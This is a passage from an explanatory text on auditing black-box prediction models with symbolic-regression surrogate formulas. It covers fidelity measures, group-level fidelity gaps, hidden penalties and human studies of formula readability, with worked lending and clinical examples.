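| sinc(x² + y), a fading wave | −0.26 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

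The 2019 method scored almost perfectly with one input but collapsed with more than one. Its restricted form explains part of this drop, but not the result for sin(xy), which the form can represent exactly because it is a function of the product xy. The tuning must have failed there. The people running the test had a competing method to promote and may have put less effort into tuning this one. Still, an R² of −2 on such a function is a bad sign. Genetic programming, the oldest of the four approaches, did best on sin(xy).

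Speed is another reason to prefer simple functions. According to Abroshan and colleagues, evaluating one G-function takes 1 to 4 seconds, and a search needs many evaluations. For a neural network that predicts the drag on yachts, Symbolic Pursuit took 215 minutes on a personal computer and their tree-based method took 45. Both agreed closely with the network, with an average R² of 0.978 for Symbolic Pursuit and 0.993 for the tree-based method.

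### One input at a time

Morales and Sheppard's method uses query access more than the other methods do. It varies one input while holding the rest fixed and records how the output changes.

Morales and Sheppard use this to find what they call a skeleton, a formula with placeholders where the constants should be. Their example is

5 · log x₁ · (sin(x₂²) + 1) − 4.

If x₂ is fixed, everything that depends on it is constant, so the output has the form c₁ · log x₁ + c₂. If x₁ is fixed, the output has the form c₃ · sin(x₂²) + c₄.

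The shape of a curve may be hard to recognise when the other inputs are fixed at a single set of values, so the program repeats the process with several sets. The curves differ, but they should share a skeleton. A neural network trained on many artificial examples processes all the curves together and proposes candidate skeletons. A genetic search then fits constants to each candidate and discards the poor ones.

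The program then merges the skeletons, adding one input at a time. This is the hard part, because a placeholder in one skeleton may stand for a function of the other inputs. In the cardiovascular formula, varying age alone gives c₁ · a + c₂ · a · e^(−a), and varying blood pressure alone gives c₃ · b + c₄ · b². To merge them, the program has to work out that c₁ is b and c₂ is −b². It generates many combinations, tests them against the black box and keeps the best. A final search refines the constants.

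In tests on known equations, the method had similar or lower errors than six others, and Morales and Sheppard report that it alone consistently recovered the correct structure. The black boxes in such tests come from short equations, so there is a correct structure to recover, which may not be true of a network trained on hospital records.

Even so, an auditor could benefit from the first half of the method alone. The skeleton c₃ · b + c₄ · b² is enough to give the auditor reason to ask whether predicted risk starts to fall at high blood pressure.

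### Formulas for single cases

A formula that only has to hold near one case can be much shorter. *Applying Genetic Programming to Improve Interpretability in Machine Learning Models* (Ferreira, Guimarães and Silva, 2020) presents an early method of this kind, GPX. It draws artificial cases from a bell-shaped distribution around the real one, runs the black box on each, and uses genetic programming to evolve a formula that fits the outputs. The formula can leave inputs out, so the ones it includes indicate which inputs matter near that case. The auditor can also differentiate the formula to see how fast the output changes with each input.

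Ferreira and colleagues compared GPX with LIME and with small decision trees on 20 datasets, using random forests, neural networks and support vector machines as the black boxes. They conclude that GPX matched the black boxes more closely. The formula they use to illustrate the method, x₁ + (x₀ − (−9.558)), simplifies to x₁ + x₀ + 9.558, a weighted sum that LIME could also have produced. A more flexible formula helps only where the black box is noticeably nonlinear within the neighbourhood.

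SLIME, which Fong and Motani introduced in 2025, changes the neighbourhood as well as the type of surrogate. It fits a formula to artificial cases near the chosen one and also to real cases, the nearest neighbours in the data. As implemented in *SymTorch*, it looks for the formula s that minimises

Σ over artificial cases of exp(−D²/σ²) · (f − s)² + M · Σ over real neighbours of (f − s)²,

where f is the black box's output, the exponential is LIME's distance weight, and M is the weight of a real neighbour. With M = 1, a real neighbour counts 2.7 times as much as an artificial case at distance σ, whether it is close by or not.

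The number of neighbours controls how local the formula is. By default, the artificial cases have half the variance of the neighbours, so using more neighbours widens the whole region. This is why Fong and Motani call the method "supralocal". The real cases keep the fit from depending entirely on artificial patients who could not exist, such as a newborn with the blood pressure of a 70-year-old.

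This version of LIME beat the original on eight benchmarks, six for classification and two for predicting a quantity. For each dataset, *SymTorch* trained a neural network as the black box and explained five randomly chosen cases. The classification tests used KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero when they agree, and about 0.026 when the black box gives 80% and 20% and the surrogate gives 70% and 30%. The other two tests used a squared error that gives more weight to points near the case being explained.

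*SymTorch* attributes the advantage to the formulas' ability to follow curves. That is plausible, but SLIME also uses real neighbours and standard LIME doesn't, so some of the gain may come from the sampling. Fitting a weighted sum to SLIME's own sample would separate the two effects. Five cases per dataset is also few for a method whose results vary from case to case.

### Why many inputs are hard

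The number of possible formulas grows quickly during the search. A formula with 11 nodes that uses only arithmetic has five operations and six leaves. There are 42 ways to arrange the tree and 4⁵ ways to assign the operations, and each leaf can be any input or a constant. The table also gives the number of functions in a 2019 metamodel with the same inputs.

| Inputs | Possible 11-node formulas | Functions in a 2019 metamodel |
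|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31 million | 3 |
| 10 | 76 billion | 55 |
| 40 | 204 trillion | 820 |

Many of these formulas are duplicates, such as a + b and b + a, but the number of distinct formulas still grows. A 40-iteration run of PySR involves hundreds of thousands of mutations and evaluations, which cover a small fraction of the possible formulas even with two inputs. Evolutionary search can work with so few because formulas similar to a good one tend to be good too, as when 0.34 · a led to 0.64 · a · b.

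Sometimes the early rounds of the search don't reveal which inputs matter. Suppose the output is x₁ · x₂ and both inputs are spread evenly around zero. Then neither c · x₁ nor c · x₂ fits better than a constant, so the search has to find the right pair by luck. There are 45 possible pairs with 10 inputs and 780 with 40.

One remedy is to discard some inputs before the search begins. PySR can optionally use a random forest to select the most useful ones. This is risky for an audit because an input that matters a great deal to very few people, such as a flag for a rare disease, contributes little to the overall fit and may be among the first discarded.

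Another approach is to split the problem. *SymTorch* gives the example of a function that passes a sum of inner functions through an outer one. If each part has 1,000 candidates, fitting both together means searching a million combinations, but fitting them separately means searching only 2,000 candidates. SymTorch can fit them separately because it records the inputs and outputs of each component of a network. An auditor with only query access has no such records, but can split the problem from outside by varying one input at a time, as Morales and Sheppard do.

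Published tests of global formulas have been fairly small. Alaa and van der Schaar recommend their method for a small to moderate number of inputs, and the largest of Crabbe and colleagues' five datasets has 13 inputs. Abroshan and colleagues rule out using any method of this type on images. GPX worked with up to 100 inputs, but it fits each formula only around a single case. *SymTorch* also suggests using local formulas where a global one fails.

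Crabbe and colleagues warn that their smooth formulas may not suit models built from decision trees, whose outputs jump at thresholds. If a lender's model raises the estimated risk of default from 10% to 30% for applicants under 25, a smooth formula will replace that jump with a slope and be wrong for applicants on both sides of the threshold. Alaa and van der Schaar fitted their smooth functions to a tree-based model for breast cancer, but it had few inputs. A credit model with thousands of trees and several hundred inputs is well beyond what any of these global methods has handled in published work, unless most of the inputs have little effect.

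## Fidelity: how closely the formula agrees with the model

Fidelity is how closely a surrogate's outputs match the black box's on a stated set of inputs. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, lists many ways to measure it, from the share of matching decisions to correlations. The same formula can do well on one measure and badly on another, and any of these scores can change a great deal when the test inputs change.

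### Five measures

In the table, f is the black box's output and g is the surrogate's. The auditor computes each measure over a set of test inputs.

| Measure | Definition | Audit question |
|---|---|---|
| Matching decisions | Share of inputs where f and g fall on the same side of the cut-off | Would people get the same decision? |
| R² | 1 − Σ(f − g)² / Σ(f − mean of f)² | Does the formula reproduce the differences between people's scores? |
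| Squared disagreement in probability | Mean of (g − f)² | How far out are the probabilities, for example where they set a price? |
| Kendall's tau | (Pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs | Would people come in the same order on a waiting list? |
| Target-Model Skill | 1 − D(g, f) / D(r, f), where D is the squared disagreement and r is a simple predictor | How much does the formula add to something simpler? |

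The share of matching decisions is easy to explain to a court or a board, but it means little when nearly all decisions go the same way. If a lender approves 97% of applicants, a formula that approves everyone matches 97% of its decisions. As a remedy, Dembinsky and colleagues mention computing agreement separately for each outcome, which here would give 100% for approvals and 0% for refusals.

Auditors should check whether a reported R² is really a squared correlation, often written r². Suppose the black box's log-odds have a variance of 1 and the formula overestimates everyone's log-odds by exactly 1.0. The squared correlation is then 1, even though R² is 0. It also helps to see the typical gap in plain units. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, the surrogates for neural networks had a mean R² of 0.941 and a mean absolute gap of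 0.269 on the log-odds scale, which corresponds to odds about 31% too high or 24% too low.

*Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (Burger, 2026) interprets squared disagreement in probability using an idea from weather-style forecasting. If the black box's probabilities are right, the squared difference between its probability and the surrogate's is the extra forecasting error expected from using the surrogate. Error here is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, coded as 1 or 0. Suppose the black box says 70%, the surrogate says 60%, and the event happens 70% of the time. The black box's expected Brier score is 0.21 and the surrogate's is 0.22. The difference, 0.01, equals (0.6 − 0.7)².

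Kendall's tau compares orderings. If the black box ranks four applicants A, B, C, D and the formula ranks them A, C, B, D, five of the six pairs are in the same order and one isn't, so tau is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. *Interpreting search result rankings through intent modeling* (2018) uses tau to compare a search engine's ranking with the ranking from a simple explanation. It distinguishes agreement on the top few documents from agreement on everything retrieved, which also matters when auditing who gets the last places on a list. Tau depends only on order, so a formula that halved all of the model's log-odds would still get 1.

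Burger's Target-Model Skill needs a stated reference predictor. If the reference is a constant, the skill is nearly the same as R², and it is exactly the same if that constant is the black box's mean output on the test inputs. A more accurate reference can be more informative. Suppose a plain weighted sum reaches an R² of 0.90 and the formula reaches 0.95. The formula's skill relative to the weighted sum is then 1 − 0.05/0.10 = 0.5. The auditor can decide whether halving the remaining disagreement with the black box justifies using a formula that is harder to read.

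### A penalty on 5% of applicants

High fidelity can coexist with a serious omission. Suppose a lender's black box computes the log-odds that an applicant will repay as

f = s − 1.0 · z.

Here s is an ordinary score with a variance of 1, and z is 1 for 5% of applicants and 0 for everyone else, independently of s. Subtracting 1.0 from the log-odds multiplies the odds by e^(−1), or 0.37. This lowers an applicant's chance of repaying, as predicted by the model, from 50% to 27%.

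Now take a surrogate that reproduces s perfectly but has no term for z. The best it can do is to spread the average penalty over everyone, so g = s − 0.05. That is 0.05 too low for 95% of applicants and 0.95 too high for the other 5%:

- mean squared gap = 0.95 × 0.05² + 0.05 × 0.95² = 0.0475
- variance of f = 1 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 1.0475
- R² = 1 − 0.0475 / 1.0475 = 0.955

Most people would call that an excellent fit. The next table adds the other measures, assuming s follows a bell curve centered on 0 and the lender approves anyone with better than even odds.

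| Measure | All applicants | Penalised applicants |
|---|---|---|
| R² | 0.955 | 0.10 |
| Matching decisions | 96.5% | 68% |
| Squared disagreement in probability | 0.002 | 0.037 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.95 | 1.00 |

All four figures look good in the middle column. In the right-hand column, the formula approves 32% of the penalised applicants, even though the black box refuses them. Tau is perfect within that group because the penalty lowers all their scores equally without changing their order, so rank agreement within a group can't reveal a penalty on the whole group.

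A penalty that affects fewer applicants can be much harsher for the same R². Subtracting 3.0 from the log-odds of 0.5% of applicants cuts their odds to 5% of their previous value, yet the best surrogate without that term still has an R² of 0.957. Such scores are not unusual with realistic models. In the clinical study just mentioned, an analyst's surrogates averaged 0.959 over 32 models, some of which had a planted penalty of 1.0 on 6% to 13% of patients.

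### The same formula on different inputs

A fidelity score depends on the set of inputs used to compute it. In the cardiovascular example, the short formula 0.64 · a · b had an R² of 0.92 over an even spread of age (a) and blood pressure (b). For fairly young people, with a = 0.2 and blood pressure still spread evenly, the R² was about −3.6. Much of the overall variation comes from age, which the formula handles fairly well. Among people of the same young age, only blood pressure varies, and as it increases, the formula keeps rising while the black box's output starts to fall.

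Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues point out in *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) that a local surrogate has an easier task. However, its average score may depend mostly on inputs some distance from the case it is supposed to explain.

Burger tested this with a small neural network that separates two interlocking crescents of points. The test used 50 locations where the network gave the two classes nearly equal probabilities, between 0.49 and 0.51. Around each one, Burger generated 3,000 artificial points, fitted a logistic regression to the network's classifications of them, and compared the two models on 4,500 new points.

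| Distance from the explained point | Share of test points | Squared disagreement | Skill against a constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.1094 | 0.258 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.0838 | 0.580 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.0437 | 0.795 |
| All | 100% | 0.0536 | 0.742 |

Disagreement between the surrogate and the network was twice as high near the explained point as it was overall. At the explained point, the surrogate's probability differed from the network's by 19 percentage points on average. Fitting the surrogate to the network's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no decisions made almost no difference.

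The test put the surrogates at a disadvantage, because each had a straight boundary where the network's was curved, and Burger's fit, unlike LIME's, gave nearby points no extra weight. Still, any average over widely spread test points includes few near the explained case, and the share of nearby points shrinks as inputs are added. With ten inputs and the same spread in each, fewer than two points in a billion would fall within 0.3 of the case. An auditor who wants to know how well a surrogate agrees with the model in that immediate neighbourhood has to place test points there deliberately.

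### Even spreads and real cases

The test inputs can come from a different source than the fitting inputs, so the auditor has to choose again between evenly spread inputs and real cases.

Besides rare combinations, an even spread can include many impossible ones. If an auditor spreads ages evenly from 18 to 80 and years of employment evenly from 0 to 60, about 45% of the imaginary applicants will have started work before they were 16, including some who started before they were born. A formula fitted to these inputs may be less accurate on real applicants because it also has to match the black box on impossible ones.

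Adding noise to real cases has a similar drawback. Burger took 250 people from a US census dataset and generated 5,000 variants of each by adding noise to five numbers: age, education, capital gains, capital losses and weekly hours. Of these variants, 72.9% broke a physical limit. Preserving the correlations between the inputs didn't help (73.2%), but drawing from the 150 most similar real records produced no violations.

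The 73% comes mostly from two of the five columns, capital gains and capital losses. When a person has neither, noise makes each value negative half the time, so at least one is negative in 75% of variants. With a different set of six inputs that left out both columns, LIME's own sampler broke a limit only 0.2% of the time. An auditor can run this check easily, and the answer depends on the data.

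When inputs are correlated, a variant can be possible and still very unlike any real case. In a breast-cancer dataset, the radius and perimeter of cell nuclei are almost perfectly correlated. When Burger added noise to each separately, 66% of the variants were unusual by a test based on distance from real records. Noise that preserved the correlation reduced this to 12%.

Burger notes that an auditor may deliberately test unrealistic inputs to explore hypothetical cases, which is a problem only if someone reads the resulting score as a statement about real people. For a global formula, it is sensible to fit on a mixture of real cases and evenly spread inputs, so that the search includes rare combinations, and to report a separate score for each. If the two scores differ a lot, the auditor learns something about where the formula fails.

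### Gaps between groups

In the loan example, the penalised 5% could be an ethnic group. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured how much fidelity varies between groups of people. They trained a neural network and a logistic regression as black boxes on each of four datasets, which covered income, passing the bar exam, death in intensive care and reoffending. Their surrogates included LIME and two global models, an additive model and a small decision tree. Except where stated in the study, none of the models took group membership as an input.

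The main measure is the average share of decisions on which the surrogate matches the model, minus that share in the worst-served group. For the neural network that predicted bar-exam results, this gap was 13.5 percentage points with the additive surrogate, 11.5 with the tree and 21.4 with LIME. That dataset has five racial groups, whereas the others compare only two. On the other three datasets, the global surrogates' gaps were never above 1.5 points. Large gaps are therefore possible but not typical, and the worst-served group was not always the minority. Surrogates with fewer inputs often had larger gaps, which is a risk of using a very short formula.

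These gaps matter most when the audit is about fairness. Balagopalan and colleagues prove a simple relation, in which "gap" means the difference between two groups' average outputs:

surrogate's gap = black box's gap + difference between the surrogate's average errors in the two groups.

In the loan example, the black box's gap is −1.0. The surrogate's errors average +0.95 for the penalised applicants and −0.05 for the rest. This difference of 1.0 cancels the black box's gap, so the surrogate's gap is exactly 0. An auditor who read only the formula would conclude that the lender treats the two groups alike.

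A formula can match the black box equally often in two groups and still misstate the difference between their approval rates. Suppose it matches 90% of decisions in each group. In one group, all the mismatches are people whom the formula approves and the black box refuses, and in the other group, they are all people whom the formula refuses and the black box approves. The formula's figure for the difference in approval rates would then be off by 20 percentage points. The auditor therefore needs the average error in each group, with its sign.

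Nobody has found a dependable way to close these gaps between groups. When Balagopalan and colleagues gave each group equal weight in fitting the trees, most gaps did not shrink much. They also retrained the bar-exam network to treat racial groups more equally. The tree's average gap between groups in matching the network's decisions then fell from 7.4 points to 0.8, but its gap on a measure of ranking rose from 5.8 to 7.0.

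In a simulation of an admissions officer who relies on such explanations, larger fidelity gaps led to larger differences in how often the officer judged men and women correctly. The officer's simulated behavior came from user studies of a different task, so this is weak evidence about real decisions.

Later work has looked at the same gap in other kinds of explanation. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) cites a study by Dai and colleagues that found explanations of neural networks often differ in fidelity between groups. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) uses pairs of sentences that differ only in words such as "she" and "he", and considers whether explanations are less faithful, less stable or more complicated for one gender. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) warns of "double jeopardy", in which the patients most exposed to discriminatory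 predictions also get the least reliable explanations.

*Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) tries to reduce such a gap in a text classifier, but it measures agreement with the words that human annotators picked out, which may not be the words the model relied on. The 2022 tests of additive models and trees are still the closest to a test of a short formula, so an auditor should measure the gap separately for each formula.

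### Fidelity and accuracy

High fidelity doesn't mean the surrogate predicts real outcomes well. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a small neural network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted one weighted sum to the network's outputs and, for comparison, another to the real costs.

| Model | R² against the network | R² against real costs |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 1 | 0.87 |
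| Weighted sum fitted to the network | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| Weighted sum fitted to real costs | not reported | 0.78 |

Although the surrogate agreed closely with the network, it predicted costs worse than a simple model built without using the network. Eshbaugh's explanation is that the network's advantage came from behaviour that a weighted sum can't reproduce.

That explains why the surrogate is worse than the network, but not why it is worse than the other weighted sum. If both sums were least-squares fits on the same data, the shortfall of 0.11 would have to come from network errors that are themselves a weighted sum of the inputs. The network's total error is only 0.13, so nearly all of it would be easy to remove. Either the network was poorly trained or the fitting and test data differed. The distinction will carry over to other cases, but the size of the shortfall probably won't.

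Eshbaugh's other test used California house prices. Eshbaugh trained the network and the surrogate on areas in the middle 80% of incomes, then tested them on the poorest and richest areas as well. Fidelity was about 0.65 in both the middle-income and the richest areas, but fell to 0.29 in the poorest. Despite having the same fidelity in the middle-income and richest areas, the surrogate predicted real prices clearly worse than the network in the former and better in the latter, because the network itself had become unreliable in the richest areas.

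### Agreement in reasons

Two models can also give nearly the same outputs while relying on different inputs. Suppose a lender's model uses only income, the surrogate uses only monthly rent, and the correlation between the two is 0.98. On real applicants, the surrogate can reach an R² of 0.98², or 0.96. But if an auditor raises one applicant's income and leaves the rent alone, the black box's output changes and the surrogate's doesn't. This difference rarely shows up in real cases, because income and rent nearly always move together, but it would be obvious in test cases spread evenly across combinations of income and rent. Rudin raises a similar objection to an analysis that inferred from a surrogate that COMPAS depends on race.

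Researchers call agreement between the surrogate's reasons and the black box's internal fidelity, and few measure it. Dembinsky and colleagues cite 34 works that compare the two models' outputs and only three that compare their reasons. One way to compare reasons is to list the most important inputs for each model's prediction and count how many appear on both lists. Another is to find, for each model, a small change to a case that would flip its decision, and check whether the two changes are similar.

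Another of Burger's experiments shows that surrogates can agree with a model about equally closely while giving different reasons for its outputs. Burger explained 250 predictions of a random forest on the census data, using LIME's fitting procedure with several ways of sampling the inputs. Shuffling some or all of the sample's columns, which breaks the links between inputs, hardly affected fidelity, and the mean squared disagreement on real neighbours stayed between 0.0064 and 0.0066. But the input with the largest weight changed in 16% to 20% of cases. Drawing a new sample from the same records alone changed it in 8%.

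Language models that were not fitted to each other also agree more closely on their answers than on how those answers change when the input changes. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models yes-or-no questions about short passages and compared the models' log-odds. They then removed one sentence at a time and compared the changes in log-odds. For a typical pair of models, the squared correlation was 0.72 for the original log-odds and 0.45 for the changes.

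For one pair of models, Chlenski and colleagues found a squared correlation of 0.66 over all questions, but only 0.42 among those whose correct answer was true and 0.35 among those whose correct answer was false. Much of the overall agreement on answers therefore came from both models distinguishing the two kinds of question. Overall agreement with a credit model can mislead in the same way if most of the variation lies between obviously good and obviously bad applicants, and the auditor cares about those in the middle.

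An auditor who can only query the black box can study the reasons for its output only in the sense of how the output responds when an input changes. A formula that matched the black box on every possible input would respond identically to every change, but it might still perform a different calculation.

### What a fidelity report should state

Burger recommends reporting fidelity, the validity of the generated inputs and the stability of the explanation separately, because any combined score requires a judgement about which matters more. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, likewise score fidelity and stability separately. Balagopalan and colleagues add that the report should give results by group. For a formula surrogate, the report should include:

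- where the fitting inputs and the test inputs came from, how many there were, and whether any input served both purposes
- the share of generated inputs that are impossible, and the rules used to decide this
- the exact measure and its scale, such as R² on log-odds, together with the score of a constant and of a plain weighted sum on the same inputs
- for each group that matters to the audit, the number of test cases, the fidelity and the average error with its sign
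- the cases with the largest disagreements, and anything they have in common
- how often the formula and the black box move in the same direction when one input changes
- which terms survive when someone repeats the fit on a new sample
- accuracy against real outcomes, if anyone has them, under its own heading

A fidelity report can easily omit the number of cases in each group. If a penalty affects 0.5% of applicants and the auditor tests 200 at random, there is a 37% chance that none of the 200 is affected, and then no measure computed on that sample can detect the penalty.

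How high the R² must be depends on the claim the auditor wants to make. An R² of 0.95 may be ample for describing how a model treats age in general, but the loan example shows that it is too low to rule out a hidden penalty. Ruling out a penalty of 1.0 from the overall R² alone would require a score above 0.955 if the penalty applied to 5% of applicants, and above 0.99 if it applied to 1%.

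## Readability: what people can do with a formula

A formula that closely matches the black box doesn't help an auditor who can't work out what it does. The surest way to test whether people can read a formula is to have them use it, for example to compute an output or say what happens when one input rises. Few researchers have tried this. *SRBench++* reports that the standard benchmark for symbolic regression measures the readability of formulas fitted to real data only by their size.

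### Computing the output and explaining the parts

A model is simulatable if a person can work through every calculation from the inputs and constants to the output in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if every input, constant and step has an intuitive explanation. Both terms come from Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), and both can be turned into tests.

The cardiovascular formula, a · b · (1 − b · e^(−a)), is easy to calculate but hard to interpret. For a = 0.2 and b = 0.9, anyone with a calculator can get 0.047 within a minute. But the part in brackets has no obvious medical meaning, and a person could compute a dozen risks correctly without noticing that the predicted risk sometimes falls as blood pressure rises.

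In a product of 42 factors, one for each medical condition, each factor is easy to explain, but doing all 42 multiplications is tedious. For a patient with only three of the conditions, the other 39 factors are all 1, so the calculation is something like 1.3 · 1.2 · 1.5 = 2.34. Lipton notes that a decision tree can likewise be huge while the path for one case is short. He suggests that simulatability may need two versions, one for the size of the model and one for the work per case.

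*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats simulatability as a stronger property than decomposability, so every simulatable model is also decomposable. This holds only if simulating a model means reasoning about it as a whole. If it means getting the right number, the cardiovascular formula is simulatable but not decomposable.

A model's type alone does not determine whether it has either property. Lipton argues that a long weighted sum or a deep tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) classifies symbolic regression as simulatable because the method searches for formulas short enough to inspect, but any particular formula it finds may still be too long.

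Decomposability also depends on the inputs. If an input is an anonymous code or a complicated index, nobody can explain the term that contains it. Even a plain weight can mislead: in Lipton's example, a model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or a negative weight, depending on whether the other inputs include old age, infancy and weak immunity. An auditor who drops a few inputs to shorten a surrogate can also change the sign of a term.

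### Preference and trust

Asking people which formula they find easier takes less effort than testing them, but it measures perceived ease rather than their ability to use the formula. Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2021), in *Model Learning with Personalized Interpretability Estimation (ML-PIE)*, had 61 participants compare formulas while a genetic search was running. Participants saw two formulas at a time and clicked on the one they found more interpretable. A neural network learned from each participant's clicks and steered the search towards formulas that person would like.

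The measure of readability that the network learned could differ a great deal from one person to the next, and participants tended to prefer the personalised formulas to those from a search with a fixed measure. So a single measure won't suit everyone. But participants didn't have to compute anything or predict how a formula would behave, and a person can like the look of a formula and still misread it.

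Trust is even less closely related to understanding. Lipton points out that trust may mean confidence that a model performs well, which good test results could establish without anyone reading the model. It may also mean feeling at ease with a model, or being willing to hand over control to it. An auditor is supposed to decide whether a system deserves trust, and a formula that only makes the auditor feel comfortable does not help with that decision.

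### A test with 334 people

The most direct test of how well people read formulas is an online survey by Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), reported in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*. They generated 1,000 random formulas with up to four variables, using arithmetic, powers, square roots, sines and cosines. The 334 respondents each answered eight multiple-choice questions, for a total of 2,672 answers, and rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 4.

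Four of the eight questions tested simulatability. Some showed a formula with one variable and asked for the matching graph. Others gave values for several variables and asked for the closest output. One sample question uses

(5x₁ + 1) / cos(x₂ − 3.14)

with x₁ = 8 and x₂ = 6.28. The top is 41 and the cosine of 3.14 is almost exactly −1, so the answer is −41.

The other four questions tested at least one part of decomposability. Participants had to say whether a formula's output is bounded, always defined, ever zero or ever negative as one variable moves through a range and the others stay fixed. The sample question uses 5 · √sin(x − 3.14) for x between −1 and 1. The correct answer is "bounded but not always defined", because the sine is negative when x is above 0 and the square root doesn't exist there.

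Virgolin and colleagues then grouped the formulas by four counts: size, number of operations, number of non-arithmetic operations such as sines and roots, and the extent to which non-arithmetic operations sit directly inside one another. They dropped groups with fewer than 10 answers, which left 73. For each group they multiplied the share of correct answers by the average confidence, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The weighted sum that best predicted this product, as a percentage, was

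score = 79.1 − 0.2 · size − 0.5 · operations − 3.4 · non-arithmetic operations − 4.5 · nested non-arithmetic operations.

A score of 71 could therefore come from 84% correct answers at 84% of full confidence, or from 95% correct answers by people who were much less sure, so it doesn't mean that 71% of people read the formula correctly.

Arithmetic carries a much smaller penalty than functions such as cosine. An extra addition brings one operation and one new input or constant, so its penalty is 0.9 points, or 0.45 per node. A cosine on its own has a penalty of 4.1 points, equal to about nine nodes of arithmetic. A cosine placed directly inside another function has a penalty of 8.6, nearly as much as ten additions. SymTorch's setting, which counts a sine or an exponential as three nodes, looks lenient by this standard.

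The score's fit is modest, with an R² of 0.545 and an average error of 26% on groups left out of the fitting. The respondents were also unusual. Virgolin and colleagues emailed the survey to research groups and university departments, then shared it on Twitter and a Reddit forum for people who enjoy mathematics. There were too few respondents to separate the experts from the rest. The researchers also pooled the two kinds of question, so an auditor can't tell from the score whether a formula is hard to calculate or hard to analyse.

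### The score on some familiar formulas

The paper doesn't specify whether a single function counts as a nesting of zero or one. The 2021 study describes the same count as the maximum length of a chain of non-arithmetic operations, which suggests one, and the 2020 paper's typical scores for short formulas fit that reading better. The table gives both versions. The choice shifts the score of every formula that contains a function by the same 4.5 points, so it matters only when comparing them with formulas that contain only arithmetic.

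| Formula | Size | Score, lone function = 0 | Score, lone function = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 · a · b | 5 | 77 | 77 |
| (5x₁ + 1) / cos(x₂ − 3.14) | 10 | 71 | 67 |
| a · b · (1 − b · e^(−a)) | 11 | 71 | 66 |
| sin(√cos x) | 4 | 58 | 53 |
| Product of 42 factors | 251 | −34 | −34 |
| Small neural network, written out | 252 | −74 | −79 |

The four-node formula, sin(√cos x), scores 14 points below the ten-node one, plausibly because it is hard to picture. It is defined only where cos x is at least 0, and it never rises above 0.84. An auditor who limited the search by size alone would still prefer it to the longer formula. But 14 points is less than the score's typical error, so the comparison is better evidence about nested functions in general than about these two formulas.

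The score is unreliable in the last two rows. A negative percentage is impossible, and the survey's formulas were much shorter than these. The score also doesn't account for a reader taking the 42-factor product one factor at a time. The third row is doubtful too, because the survey contained no exponentials or logarithms, the functions that auditors of risk models are most likely to meet.

Even so, Virgolin and colleagues used the score in place of size in a genetic search on 13 datasets. The resulting formulas were often longer but contained fewer functions, and their errors were lower or about the same. They called these formulas "arguably" more interpretable, based on their own impression from reading them. The search program *pyNSGP* offers the score as an option.

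*A Comparison of Structural Complexity Metrics for Explainable Genetic Programming* (Brotto Rebuli, Giacobini and colleagues, 2023) tested the score and seven other measures on six datasets. In one search, for a formula to predict the heating needs of buildings, the best result found with the score was a constant, which was easy to read but useless because it used none of the inputs. Searches that limited only the non-arithmetic operations, or only their nesting, returned formulas too big to analyse. Treating the score's four counts as separate goals generally gave the most readable results, but here too the researchers judged readability themselves.

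### Visible workings and missed mistakes

People who can compute a model's output may still fail to notice when it is absurd. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people recruited online estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. The model was a weighted sum of either two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Some participants saw the weights and others saw only the predictions. For typical apartments, every version predicted the same price.

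In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, participants also guessed what the model would predict. Those who could see the two-input model came closest (p < 0.001). Those who could see the eight-input model did worst, even compared with people who saw no weights. A surrogate with eight weights and a constant would be very short for this field.

The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it badly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Participants who saw the model's weights stayed closer to the inflated price than those who didn't (p = 0.003). The result held when Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues repeated the experiment with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical US levels (p < 0.001). For a less unusual apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, neither group departed significantly further from the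 model's price in either experiment. The effect is clear only for the strangest case, but auditors most want to catch cases like that.

The $350,000 weight was on the screen throughout, so a participant who thought about it could have predicted the mistake. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that information overload led people busy with the weights to overlook the unusual apartment. Their later experiments support this. In the third, 1,000 people estimated every price before they knew there would be a model, and those who then saw the weights corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, the harm from seeing the weights essentially disappeared for participants who were shown a note that an apartment was unusual.

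People's reported confidence in a model was a poor guide to how closely they followed its predictions. In the first experiment, people who saw the two-input model reported a quarter of a point more confidence in its predictions, on a five-point scale, than people with the hidden eight-input model, but they did not follow the predictions more closely. In the second experiment, the difference in confidence was not significant.

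The participants were members of the public pricing apartments, and an auditor who is looking for faults may well do better. But the remedies that worked take almost no effort. Before opening the formula, the auditor can write down the output they expect for a few dozen cases, including odd combinations of inputs, and then compare. It also seems wise to keep a list of unusual cases next to the formula, since they won't stand out in the formula itself.

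### Showing behaviour instead of symbols

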